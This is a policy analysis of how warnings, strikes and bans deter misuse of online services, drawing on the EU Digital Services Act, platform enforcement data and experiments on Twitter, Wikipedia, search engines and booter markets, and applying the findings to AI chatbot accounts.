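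Some parts of ChatGPT do resemble a platform. Users can publish customised versions of the chatbot, called GPTs, in a public store, and developers can post in a forum. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers both, along with ChatGPT, its search function and the video generator Sora. It mentions complaints, outside disputes and Article 23 suspensions, so OpenAI evidently accepts that these rules apply to at least part of its business.

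Someone who keeps publishing GPTs full of plainly illegal material should therefore get a warning and then a suspension under Article 23. Article 23 probably does not apply to the person who asked for a fake bank email, because they published nothing. They may still have a right to be told why if OpenAI closes their account, because ChatGPT stores users' conversations and so arguably counts as a hosting service.

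If it does, Article 18 would apply too, and could matter more than any rule about warnings. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities of anything that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. That standard looks lower than the one OpenAI's reviewers applied to the Tumbler Ridge shooter, although Article 18 would not have covered a user in Canada.

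Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only "some aspects" of Claude's website and app as covered by the Act, and notes that the official reporting forms do not always suit such a service. It mentions blocking illegal web addresses in search results and acting against accounts. Anthropic has not had to meet the stricter rules for very large services, because it put its EU user numbers well below the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

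OpenAI's procedures already look somewhat like those the Act requires of platforms. OpenAI said in its 2024 description of them that software tracks each account's violations and automatically sends warnings that the account may be closed. People typically review the individual violations that could lead to closure, and a person reviews appeals.

Its figures are less helpful. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service in its 2025 data, so 1,000 suspensions could mean that 1,000 people lost access, or that ten lost access and 990 only got an email. One piece of content can also add several actions to the count. Companies can report sanctions on the forms, but not what users did after a warning.

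Researchers may be able to get that information another way. The Act lets approved researchers request data from very large services to study the risks those services pose and whether their countermeasures work. If OpenAI lists warnings and bans among its countermeasures, a researcher could ask how many warned users in the EU broke the rules again. OpenAI might object that private chats fall outside the designation.

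### One account, several people

Suppose Ana pays for her family's internet connection and for one ChatGPT account that everyone at home uses. Her 16-year-old son shares films illegally through the connection and repeatedly asks the chatbot to write threatening messages to a classmate. Her 11-year-old daughter uses the account for homework because she is too young for her own under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which set the minimum age at 13, or higher where national law requires it. Ana has done nothing wrong, but both contracts are in her name.

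| Rules | Does Ana's innocence matter? | What the family could lose |
|---|---|---|
| France, original 2009 law | Only if she proves that someone else misused the connection | Internet access for up to a year |
| France today | Partly, because she must still supervise the connection | Up to €1,500, if the case gets past the second notice |
| Cox's ladder | Only if she persuades the copyright owner | Internet access |
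| Canada | There is no penalty to contest | Nothing, unless the copyright owner sues |
| Article 23, if the son posted illegal content on a platform | Yes, as part of the judgement | The account, for a time |
| ChatGPT | Only if OpenAI accepts her explanation | The account and everyone's conversations |

French law holds Ana responsible for her connection no matter who used it. This makes the agency's job easier and is rather hard on the parent of a teenager. But the notice is probably most useful in a case like this, because it reaches someone who did not know about the violation, has good reason to stop it and has more influence over the boy than any company does.

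Article 23 refers to the person who provides the illegal content, but a platform usually sees only an account. If a family shares an account and the son posts five illegal items while the others post 500 harmless ones, only about 1% of the items are illegal. The platform might reasonably decide not to suspend the account, and the son would then benefit from the others' good behaviour. If the platform does suspend it, the rest of the family loses access too.

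Ana has a weaker case with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* advises account holders to make sure that "only authorized users have access". That is good advice about stolen passwords, but Ana gave her son the password herself. A chatbot company does have better evidence than an IP address. A reviewer might notice that whoever wrote the threats also asked for help with that school's chemistry homework. But using this evidence means building a picture of each family member from their conversations, which is close to the profiling that the European court wanted to prevent.

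Separate accounts would solve much of this for the son. OpenAI could then sanction only him, and it notifies parents when it bans their teenager. His sister would still have to use someone else's account or go without.

A company with a shared login has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose 30 people at a design agency use one account, and one of them repeatedly asks for help with fraud. Banning the account would stop everyone's work, so a disgruntled employee could shut the others out with a handful of forbidden requests. With separate logins, or an ID for each person in an app built on the model, the AI company could suspend one employee and the agency could deal with that person itself. The risk of losing a job is likely to deter an employee far more than the risk of losing a chatbot. However, the employer may learn what its staff ask the chatbot, including questions unrelated to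 work.

If an account has several users, the warning should at least give the date and time of the request. Ana or the agency could then work out who sent it, while a fraudster working alone would learn very little about how the filter works.

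## Warnings and strikes on social media

Social networks warn, restrict and ban people much as AI companies do. They have been doing this for longer, and because most posts are public, outside researchers can see what people do after a warning.

According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, a first strike on Facebook usually brings only a warning. Strikes two to six temporarily block particular features, and later strikes stop the user from posting for increasingly long periods. YouTube also starts with a warning and closes a channel after three strikes within 90 days. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which describes both systems, found no published research on how systems that fight abuse should choose between several sanctions. Outsiders therefore can't easily check why Facebook waits until about the seventh strike to impose heavy penalties. Facebook used to block people from posting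 for 30 days much sooner. Bickert wrote that these long blocks made it harder to spot patterns of violations and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer, presumably because users can't get more strikes while they are blocked from posting.

### A warning from a stranger on Twitter

The best-known experiment on warnings took place on Twitter in the summer of 2020. Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, in *Short of Suspension*, wanted to warn people who had good reason to believe the threat, so they looked for followers of users whom Twitter had just suspended. They downloaded 600,000 tweets containing words from a list of hateful terms and picked out the users who had opened their accounts that year, because they expected Twitter to suspend newer accounts more often. They saved lists of these users' followers, and within two weeks Twitter had suspended 59 of the users. From the followers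 of suspended users, the researchers selected people who used hateful terms in at least 3% of their own tweets. This gave them 4,327 people, each of whom followed one of 27 suspended users.

They randomly divided these people into seven groups and sent one public tweet to each person in six of them. The seventh group received nothing. The tweets came from accounts the researchers had created, with about 100 followers each, so recipients heard from a stranger rather than from Twitter. Each tweet named the suspended account and gave hateful language as the suspected reason. Some of the wording appears in NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021). One version continued: "If you continue to use hate speech, you might get suspended temporarily." A harsher one warned that the recipient could permanently lose their posts, friends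 and followers. A politer one acknowledged the recipient's right to express themselves, then asked them to keep in mind that hate speech could get them suspended.

Before the experiment, about 7% of the average participant's tweets contained hateful terms. In the week after the warning, that share fell by 0.7 percentage points, or 10%, compared with people who received no warning. Participants averaged about eight tweets a day, so the warnings prevented roughly two hateful tweets that week for every five people warned. A month later, the effect had disappeared.

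The polite version seemed to work best, with a fall of perhaps 15–20%. The two versions about the consequences of losing an account did worst, with effects too small to distinguish from zero. But the differences between the versions could be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence that politeness helps.

The recipients had not been punished themselves but had learned that Twitter had punished someone they followed, so the researchers describe the effect as general deterrence. They suggest that the tweets may have worked by making people think about their language rather than by frightening them, which would explain why threatening them with a heavier loss worked no better.

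More than 200 people replied to the warnings, according to Popular Science's *Polite warnings are surprisingly good at reducing hate speech on social media*. Some were angry, and others asked which of their tweets had prompted the warning. The researchers looked for signs that warnings made people more hateful, as Sherman's theory of defiance might predict, and found none. They could not tell whether an official warning from Twitter would have frightened people more or provoked them. They also worried that official warnings would publicise mistaken suspensions, because each warning names a suspended user and suggests what that person did.

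### A prompt before the reply goes out

Twitter ran its own, much larger test in early 2021. When a user was about to post a reply that the company's software judged offensive, a message asked whether they wanted to review it first. They could edit the reply, delete it or send it unchanged, and the message threatened no penalty. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, randomly assigned 219,052 users to see these prompts or not, and recorded what they did over six weeks.

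Users who saw the prompts posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies and about as many replies overall. They sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of 100 edited replies, 37 became less offensive, 60 stayed equally offensive and three became more offensive. In 18 of the 60, the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks.

The prompts also became less effective with repetition, as users cancelled 11% of their first prompted replies and a smaller share of later ones. People who often wrote offensive replies reacted to their first prompt in much the same way as people who wrote only one such reply, so they could be influenced at first. Twitter funded the study and employed all three researchers at the time.

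A chatbot company could copy the idea by asking users whether they really want to continue before the chatbot responds to a risky request. That might help someone typing a threat in anger, but it would probably do little to stop a fraudster who has already decided to send a phishing email.

### What YouTube and Meta publish

The companies' own figures on warned users look far more impressive than a 6% or 10% reduction. In 2019, YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* reported that 94% of people with a first strike never got a second, and offered this as proof that the system worked. YouTube then added a warning before the first strike. In 2023, YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* reported that more than 80% of warned creators never break the rules again. The table lists these figures with Meta's claims.

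| Claim | Whom it covers | Period | Number of people | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2019: 94% never got a second strike | People with a first strike | "Never", with no dates | Not given | None |
| YouTube, 2023: more than 80% never broke the rules again | Creators who had received a warning | "Never", with no dates | Not given | None |
| Facebook, 2023: nearly 80% did not break the rules again | Users with few strikes | 60 days | Not given | None |
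| Meta, 2024: "less likely" to break the same rule again | People who removed a strike by taking a course | Not given | Not given | Not specified |

YouTube's figures have the same weaknesses as Facebook's, and its count of creators who "never" reoffend includes those warned only a week earlier. At face value, 6% of people reoffended before the company introduced its gentler first step and up to 20% did so afterwards. The two figures probably aren't comparable, since the first counts strikes and the second counts any violation, and YouTube may also have become better at detecting violations.

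In the Twitter prompt experiment, most users who wrote an offensive reply did not write another during the study, whether or not they saw a prompt. The share was 62% among those who saw no prompt and 64% among those who did, a difference of less than two percentage points. Both figures somewhat overstate how many people stopped, because some joined late and had little time to write another offensive reply.

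Meta offers first-time violators a course that removes the strike once they finish it. Between 12 January and 10 April 2025, more than 7.1 million Facebook users opened the notice about their violation, over 2.6 million started the course and over 2.1 million finished it. Meta's *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies* (2024) claims that people became less likely to break the same rule again. However, only about three in ten of those who opened the notice finished the course, and they were probably the ones who cared most about their record.

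YouTube offers a similar course but doesn't remove the warning until the creator has gone 90 days without breaking the same rule. A creator who breaks it sooner gets a strike, so the threat of a penalty remains after the course, whereas Meta clears the record immediately. Comparing the two could help show whether the course or the threat matters more, but neither company has published the numbers needed to do this.

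One moderation professional interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) had analysed repeat offending on several platforms and found that repeat offenders were "an exceedingly small percent of people".

### What blocked Wikipedia editors do next

Wikipedia publishes a log of every block its volunteer moderators impose, so researchers can track blocked editors for months afterwards. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) studied 6,026 editors who had been active for at least a month before moderators first blocked them, for offences such as personal attacks or repeatedly undoing other people's edits. The blocks were temporary, and half lasted a day or less.

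Moderators blocked 38.5% of these editors again within six months, and 15.4% within a week. The paper's introduction gives a lower six-month figure, 18%, for "established members", a term it doesn't define. Within the same six months, 30% of all the blocked editors stopped taking part in discussions, and a third of those who stopped did so during the block. Wikipedia uses temporary blocks to keep people in the community, so it counts a departure as a loss.

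Editors blocked for longer than a day were no less likely to reoffend than those with shorter blocks, but more of them left within a month (30%, compared with 24%). Similarly, a larger fine made little further difference in Říčany. The evidence on blocks is weaker, however, because moderators presumably gave longer blocks to worse offenders, which could hide a deterrent effect.

The editors who were most active before their block were less likely than others to leave, but also less likely to reform. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people with the most to lose are the easiest to deter. Perhaps these editors thought moderators would tolerate them, or they were more attached to the arguments that had led to their blocks.

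### Coming back under another name

Some people return to Wikipedia through new accounts after being permanently banned. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, used Wikipedia's records of accounts that moderators had traced to the same person. They found 8,551 people or organisations that had opened a new account after a ban and lost that one too. Together they had made 32,661 such returns, an average of nearly four each.

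Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days of the ban. They typically lasted three and a half days, compared with 18 days for the first account, and made more edits per day. But 31.8% of them lasted longer than the account they replaced. The owners of these longer-lasting accounts seem to have learned from the ban what to hide. They chose usernames less like their old ones and used slightly fewer swear words, but went on editing many of the same pages.

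People who returned after a ban had been less blatant than vandals who did not. They had typically been active for 18 days before their first ban, compared with four hours for the vandals, and they swore less. So a company that studies only its most obvious abusers will probably underestimate how many return.

The study can't show what share of banned people evade their bans. It includes only those whom moderators caught a second time, so it misses people who were never found and those who came back and behaved well. Reddit's official statistics, which the researchers cite, suggest that its moderators identify only 10% of evaders. If a chatbot company also identified only 10% of evaders and found 1,000, it would have missed another 9,000.

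Niverthi and colleagues also trained software to recognise returning users from what they wrote and which pages they edited. After three edits, it ranked a returning user above an ordinary new one about 85% of the time. An AI company could probably do something similar with conversations, which contain more text than Wikipedia edits, though it would have to keep more personal detail about the people it bans.

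### Moving to another site

A ban can also push people to another service. In 2015 Reddit closed several communities known for abuse, and *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) cites research showing that hate speech fell among former members who stayed on the site. That research could not show what the people who left did elsewhere. *Who, Why, and How*, which also draws on later studies, concludes that closing or restricting a community often displaces harmful behaviour instead of eliminating it.

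In a 2021 study described by Niverthi and colleagues, Ali and colleagues followed users banned from Twitter for toxic behaviour to Gab, a network with looser rules. The users posted more there but reached fewer people. The bans therefore probably reduced any harm that came from how many people read the posts, but may have increased any harm that came from the users encouraging each other. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers behind the Twitter warnings, told Popular Science that activity on Telegram rose sharply after British white nationalists were suspended. He and his colleagues tested warnings partly because a warned user has less reason to leave.

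### Do explanations and fair treatment help?

Hiding offensive content did not change users' behaviour in two randomised trials with 200,000 people on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, described in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*. In an earlier trial on the same site, Kim and colleagues showed people joining a community a single screen of guidelines about kind behaviour, and other users then reported fewer comments. Telling people the rules may affect their behaviour in a way that quietly enforcing them does not.

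Explanations after a removal may help too. In 2019 Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found that Reddit users who were told why a post was removed were less likely to have later posts removed. Tyler and colleagues found a similar benefit that year among people who received information about the rules in the week after a removal. According to *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025), a review of such research, longer explanations worked better, and it made no difference whether a person or a bot sent them.

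*Who, Why, and How*, which analysed 11.8 million Reddit removal notices from 2021 to 2025, partly contradicts this. Longer notices were associated with more resistance, meaning that moderators kept removing the person's posts. The link was strongest for harmful or illegal content and for low-quality posts. But notices that gave reasons were associated with less resistance, so the problem may be length more than explanation. If so, an AI company should state the rule and the reason in a sentence or two.

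In the same study, users were more likely to keep posting without further trouble after a notice from a bot than after one from a human moderator. The researchers think this is because people take a bot's decision less personally. But more than half of the bots' notices concerned matters such as an account being too new to post, which users can fix by waiting, compared with about 15% of notices from moderators' personal accounts. Bots also did better within each type of violation, but even there they may have handled the simpler cases.

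The Reddit explanations were not assigned at random, so communities that explain their decisions may also be better run in other ways. The same caution applies to the evidence that fair treatment makes people comply. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil could not ask Wikipedia editors whether they thought their blocks were fair, so they looked at how the editors appealed. Those who apologised were less likely to reoffend, and those who challenged the moderators with angry questions were somewhat more likely to.

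Editors whose appeals succeeded were also more likely to reform, although their blocks were typically shortened by only 22 hours. The researchers think a successful appeal persuades people that the system takes them seriously. But Wikipedia's moderators usually grant an appeal when the editor admits the offence and convincingly promises to stop, so they may have been good at recognising who would keep the promise.

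The EU requires hosting services to give users reasons for a sanction. This could have provided a large test of deterrence, but no study seems to have measured whether these statements reduce later violations. Online platforms must also send the statements to a public database, but studies cited in *Record Sufficiency* (2026) found large differences between platforms in what they submit. The statements also contain no personal data, so researchers can't use the database to tell whether the same person has reoffended.

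### Misuse without an audience

Most of this evidence concerns public posts. The study closest to private misuse looked at Pigg Party, a Japanese app whose users, many of them teenage girls, talk through cartoon avatars and in private messages. In *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users*, Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025) used software to find people who seemed likely to commit or suffer offences linked to sexual grooming, such as asking for photos or a meeting. The software analysed patterns of contact, not the content of messages. Over 138 days in 2022, 12,842 of these people received a message and 12,844 similar people did not.

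The message told players that their way of playing might get them into trouble, because it resembled that of people who had run into trouble before. It then listed three rules: don't ask for or reveal contact details, don't arrange to meet, and don't send pictures of yourself. It did not accuse anyone or threaten a penalty.

Violations among warned women were 22% lower than in the comparison group for the first two weeks, and 11–16% lower until the twelfth week. These women used the app on about as many days as the comparison group, so the drop was not due to them leaving. The warning had no clear effect on men. A second message also reduced women's violations for four weeks, but a third had no detectable effect.

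The difference between women and men may reflect who was breaking the rules and why. A girl who sends her photo to a predator has broken the rules too, so many of the women may have been potential victims who recognised the danger. The researchers conclude that the indirect warning did not change the behaviour of likely offenders, who are more often men. A gentle notice from a chatbot company might similarly help a teenager who is drifting into danger without deterring an adult who knows what he wants. The study counted only the violations that moderators found.

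Even on Pigg Party, another person was always present, but someone who asks a chatbot for a fake bank email has no audience. A ban is therefore a smaller penalty than on Twitter, where banned people lose followers they can't take with them. General deterrence is also weaker. Yildirim and colleagues could point to a suspended account that the recipient had chosen to follow, but chatbot users rarely know anyone whose account the company has closed. Nobody else is in the conversation to report the request, so the company depends on its own software and reviewers.

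People who misuse AI services also often have different motives from people who post abuse on social media. Posting an insult is satisfying right away, and some people regret it a minute later, which is why a prompt to reconsider can work. A fraudster who uses AI to write an email wants it for what it will achieve later. Some private misuse of AI is impulsive too.

Outsiders could do much of this research because old tweets and Wikipedia's block log are public. ChatGPT conversations are private, so only OpenAI, or researchers it gives access, could run the equivalent of the Twitter experiment and see whether warned users ask for the same thing again.

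## Warnings to people seeking child abuse images or attacking computers

Web searches are as private as conversations with a chatbot, but several search services have let researchers measure what users do after seeing a warning. Most of this research concerns people who look for sexual images of children. They see the warning when they search, often while believing that nobody can identify them, and it usually combines a threat with an offer of help. Researchers have also tested warnings on people who break into computers or pay others to knock websites offline.

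These warnings can affect whether people start, continue or seek help, and how much misuse there is overall. A warning that improves one of these outcomes may not improve the others.

### A search engine on the Tor network

One search engine on Tor, a network that hides its users' identity and location, blocks any search containing one of 1,281 terms linked to child abuse images and shows a warning page instead of results. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* compared 70 days when the engine showed its old warning with 70 days in autumn 2025 when it showed nine new ones. Over the whole period, 3.1 million of 19.6 million searches, almost one in six, triggered a warning.

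All the new warnings linked to an anonymous self-help programme. One was neutral and only described the programme. The other eight stressed the law, the harm to children, the person's ability to change, or the distress such searches cause the searcher, with one version about losses and one about gains for each theme. The engine switched to a different message each day, and on every tenth day it chose among them at random. The random days give the fairest comparison because all the messages were shown on the same day.

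On the random days, 12.2% of the neutral warnings led to a click on a help link. The other eight warnings all had higher click rates. The highest, almost 20%, was for the warning that told people that searching for such images adds to the harm. Threats of arrest ranked in the middle, which makes sense on a network whose users know that the police can rarely trace them.

The old warning had a click rate of only 8.7%, so even the neutral message was an improvement. The researchers attributed this mainly to a simpler page that displayed the help programme more prominently. The click rate over the whole campaign was 15.7%, so the new layout may account for about half of the gain and the wording for the rest.

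The share of searches that were banned, however, did not detectably change. It was 15.83% before the campaign and 15.84% during it.

Both results can be right. A click shows only what one person did just after one warning. They can open the self-help programme, close it and search again, and the researchers could not tell how many did because the search engine keeps no record of individuals. The share of banned searches covers everyone on the site, including people who arrived that day and had never seen a warning there.

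Even a real benefit could be too small to see in a total that varies from day to day. For every 1,000 warnings, the old page produced about 87 clicks and the new ones about 157. If each of the extra 70 clicks came from a different person and one in ten of those people permanently gave up searching, seven people would have stopped.

The study could also have missed a fairly large change, since its estimate of the effect at launch ranges from a drop of about 22% in the share of banned searches to a rise of about 11%. Comparing the messages was even harder, because if Monday's message kept someone away for a week, the drop would have shown up on days when other messages were shown.

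The campaign also can't show what would happen without a warning, because the old page was a warning too. Searches for child abuse images on this engine had already fallen by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, while its total searches doubled. But the engine was blocking results during those years, so people may have left because they found nothing.

### Google and Pornhub

Google's logs link the searches a person makes in one session, so it can follow that person for the length of the session, which may be from a few minutes to a day. Since 2013, it has shown a box above the results of searches for child abuse images. In most countries the box mainly told people how to report illegal images, until Google replaced it in February 2025 with one that stresses the consequences and links to anonymous help.

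*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared about 700,000 sessions in nine countries where Google showed its reworded warning box with about 370,000 in five countries where it shows no box. After the change, the share of sessions in which people searched for abuse material again was 3.8 percentage points lower than expected from the trend in the comparison countries. Among European countries alone, the difference was 5.6 points. The new wording therefore reduced repeat searches compared with the old wording, at least for a few hours.

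The evidence is reasonably good but not conclusive. The researchers had only about three weeks of data from before the change, a short time to check that the two groups of countries were following the same trend. They abandoned a third comparison, between languages within the same countries, because it failed that check. The first two authors work for Google, which has not published the underlying data.

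Some of the people in the data were probably not looking for illegal images. In March 2025 police arrested a former Danish politician over such material, and many Danes searched for news about it. A person who searched once out of curiosity looks the same as an offender who stopped after one attempt. Denmark was one of the comparison countries, so the researchers think the episode made the new box look less effective than it was.

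Google's logs can't show where people went next, so someone who closed the page and gave up looks the same as someone who closed it and opened Tor.

In February 2021 Pornhub, a legal pornography site, began warning British users whose searches suggested an interest in child abuse images. In March 2022 it added a chatbot with prewritten replies, which referred people to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) found in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* that 82% of the roughly 2.2 million sessions with a warning had only one. In a group of 5,637 sessions, warnings seemed to make no difference.

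The 82% has the same weakness as Facebook's figure of nearly 80%, because the evaluators had no data from before the warnings began. Pornhub also recognised sessions by a small file in the user's browser, which private browsing deletes. Someone who came back every week in a private window would count each time as a new person who had stopped after one warning.

Comparing periods with and without the chatbot gives a better clue. In July 2021, when users saw only the warning, 0.101% of British searches triggered it. The figure was 0.080% a year later, with the chatbot running, and 0.088% in July 2023, while the chatbot was off for about a month. This would fit the chatbot reducing such searches by perhaps a tenth or a fifth. But Pornhub had also changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before it turned the chatbot off, and many other things can change from one July to the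 next.

The Internet Watch Foundation developed the chatbot with the charity that runs Stop It Now. The foundation's *reThink Chatbot evaluation* credits the chatbot with a decrease in searches, but the evaluators were more cautious and wrote that several factors could have contributed.

Few people on Pornhub asked for help. The table compares the three services.

| Service | Warning | How often it led people to a help service |
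|---|---|---|
| Tor search engine | Old page | 8.7% of warnings |
| Tor search engine | New messages, whole campaign | 15.7% of warnings |
| Google, nine countries | New box | 0.73% of sessions |
| Google, United Kingdom | Old box, then new box | 0.5%, then 1.7% of sessions |
| Pornhub, United Kingdom | Warning and chatbot | About 0.02% of displays (490 visits from 2.8 million) |

The differences don't show that Tor users are twenty times as keen to get help as Google users, because the Tor page offered little else to click on, while Google put its links above ordinary results. Pornhub's users could carry on watching legal videos, and most did. Some of the words that triggered Pornhub's chatbot were also ambiguous, so some people who saw the chatbot didn't need it.

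Clicks are also only a first step, and none of the three studies followed people long enough to see whether help led them to stop. The evaluators could link 68 calls and chats on the Stop It Now helpline to Pornhub's warning or chatbot. Google's new box brought an immediate rise in visits to all five help services with usable daily figures. The rise ranged from about one extra visitor a day in Ireland to 33 in the United Kingdom and 58 in Germany, although the German estimate is very uncertain.

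### Fake websites

Researchers have tested whether a warning stops people from starting by building fake websites, known as honeypots, and randomly varying what visitors see first. They can't use illegal images, so most of the experiments advertised "barely legal" pornography, a legal category that presents adults as very young.

Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, used a fake site for sharing images. One group of visitors went straight to its front page. A second first saw a text warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal, and a third saw the same warning with an animation. Of those who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw the text alone and 38% of those who saw it with the animation.

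After the text warning, 57% of visitors turned back, but 40% turned back with no warning, so the text probably stopped only about 17 in every 100 visitors.

The content of the message seems to matter. In an earlier trial, *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues randomly assigned 419 people to five groups, one of which saw no warning. Warnings about the law and the police had the largest effects. Warnings about harm had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance because each group had only about 84 people. On Tor, by contrast, harm messages drew the most clicks. But the fake site measured whether people turned back, while the Tor study measured whether they clicked on help, and a message may be better at one than the other. Visitors to an ordinary website also have more reason to believe that the police can trace them than Tor users do.

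*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024) describes a trial with 474 men aged 18 to 30, in which messages offering confidential help dissuaded about as many visitors as threats did. This is encouraging for services whose users don't believe threats.

The results on Tor are a reason not to rely on asking people which messages would work. People who rated possible messages for researchers expected those about distress and self-control to be best at getting searchers to seek help, but on Tor the distress messages came last among the eight.

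The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions, which rates crime prevention programmes, classes these warnings as "Effective". The warnings stopped some people from entering one website, but those people may have gone to another. Some may have left because a police warning made the site look like a trap. The experiments also cannot show how people committed to finding illegal images would respond, because the researchers advertised legal material.

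### Banners on attacked computers

Computer intruders have already committed an offence by the time they can read a warning, so it is hard to deter entry this way. For *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), the criminologist David Maimon and his co-authors tested how a warning affects intruders once they are in. They set up decoy computers for hackers to attack, only some of which showed intruders a warning banner. They recorded 1,058 break-ins in an experiment with 86 computers and 3,768 in another with 502.

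The banner shortened intruders' visits, but it didn't make them leave immediately or return less often. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, which means that people keep offending but limit how much they do to lower the risk. The banner shortened repeat visits less on computers with a fast internet connection. Those are more useful to an attacker, so perhaps intruders thought them worth the risk.

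Intruders may do as much harm in a shorter visit by working faster, so later experiments looked at what they did while inside the system. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, tested whether a surveillance message affected the commands intruders typed, and found some signs that it discouraged them. In another of Maimon's studies, summarized in the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*, a banner had no statistically significant effect on whether intruders looked around the system or changed its file permissions, the settings that control who can read or alter a file.

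Overall, the banners seem to have affected how long intruders stayed more than what they did. This may be because automated programs carry out some break-ins, and warnings don't deter programs. Similarly, a warning email would not stop a script that sends thousands of requests to an AI model, at least until the script's owner read it.

### Police adverts against paid attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or someone's home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month. Many of their customers are teenagers who want to knock opponents out of online games, and many wrongly believe this is legal.

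From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people in the country who searched for denial-of-service attacks for hire that such attacks are illegal. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, compared the number of attacks on British and American targets, as recorded by decoy machines that attackers unknowingly used. It set both countries' totals at 100 in June 2016 and measured how steeply they rose. During 2017 the slope was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to about zero.

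British attacks began to grow again in August, about two months after the adverts stopped. *Assessing the Aftermath*, a later study of the same market by Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, reports that the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. If the adverts were responsible, this is one of the cheapest successes in the research on warnings, and one of the few visible in total misuse.

There are reasons to doubt that the adverts caused the half year without growth in attacks. The researchers counted victims in each country and assumed that most attackers live in the same country as their victims. They compared only two countries, one with adverts and one without. On 19 December 2017, days before the campaign, a British court gave a 19-year-old a suspended sentence for offences linked to a large booter. Attacks on British targets fell by about 20% for three weeks afterwards. The sentencing could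 explain a dip in January, but probably not half a year without growth.

Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked by correcting users' common belief that these attacks are harmless and practically legal. They doubt that fear explains the result. They also suspect that the adverts mainly deterred new customers and had little effect on existing ones. If so, the campaign worked on the people who are easiest to influence, first-time buyers who did not know the law.

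Other European police forces copied the idea. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns from 2021 and 2022, again by comparing countries with and without adverts. The campaigns ran in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Portugal, according to ONE Conference's announcement of a talk about the results, *The effect of online ad campaigns on cybercrime*. Vu and colleagues describe the short-term effects as mixed.

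The British result may therefore have been partly luck, or the method may work less well in other countries. Players in a small country often compete against foreigners, so a Danish teenager who was deterred might otherwise have attacked someone in Germany, and counts of Danish victims would miss the improvement. Ten years of news about arrests may also have left fewer people unaware of the law.

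### Taking down the sellers

Police have also acted against people who sell attacks. Collier and colleagues looked for periods between 2016 and 2019 when attacks fell well below the expected number, and found five that matched a known event.

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its section for attack services, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
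| Sentencing of the British 19-year-old, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police shut down the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of three makers of an attack tool, autumn 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

This method can overstate the effect of police action, because the researchers found the dips first and then looked for causes. Other court cases had no visible effect, and different kinds of action overlapped. In December 2016, for example, police in several countries arrested 34 users and interviewed and cautioned 101 suspects. Any effect of those measures would fall within the 13 weeks after the forum's decision, so it can't be separated from the effect of the decision itself.

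After the April 2018 shutdown, attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks. Collier and colleagues believe the attacks were reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. This is one of the clearest examples of something like Sherman's defiance in research on online warnings and sanctions, although it was a response to losing a service, not to a notice.

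Police tried a larger operation in December 2022, when they seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those working at the time. In May 2023 they seized another 13 addresses. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped the police choose the targets, found that 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters targeted in May came back, typically within two days.

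The returning sites used new addresses and lost 80–90% of their visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% after the first wave of seizures, but the drop lasted six weeks at most, and the second wave made little difference. So the seizures hurt particular sellers far more than the trade as a whole. Some customers probably found other sellers, and some of the remaining attacks didn't involve booters.

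Anyone who tried to visit a seized site saw a page about the operation and the law, so the seizures also served as warnings. Britain's National Crime Agency also ran fake booters. People who registered on them got a message about the legal consequences, and police visited a few of them. The agency revealed this in March 2023 so that customers would wonder whether any other service was real. Vu and colleagues found that people in the booters' chat groups became less confident of their safety and that some operators left the business. They couldn't separate the effect of the fake sites from that of the seizures.

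Only about 2% of these customers' visits to the seized sites came through a service that hides the user's location, and none came through Tor, so a threat of being identified is more believable to them than to someone on Tor. A quarter of the visitors went to more than one of the seized sites, so they knew of at least one alternative.

### The same message in a chatbot

OpenAI advises developers to warn users who try to get child abuse images, and refers developers to Stop It Now for guidance. It lists these warnings as an additional step for developers who are "ready to do more", after basics such as clear rules and a way for users to report abuse.

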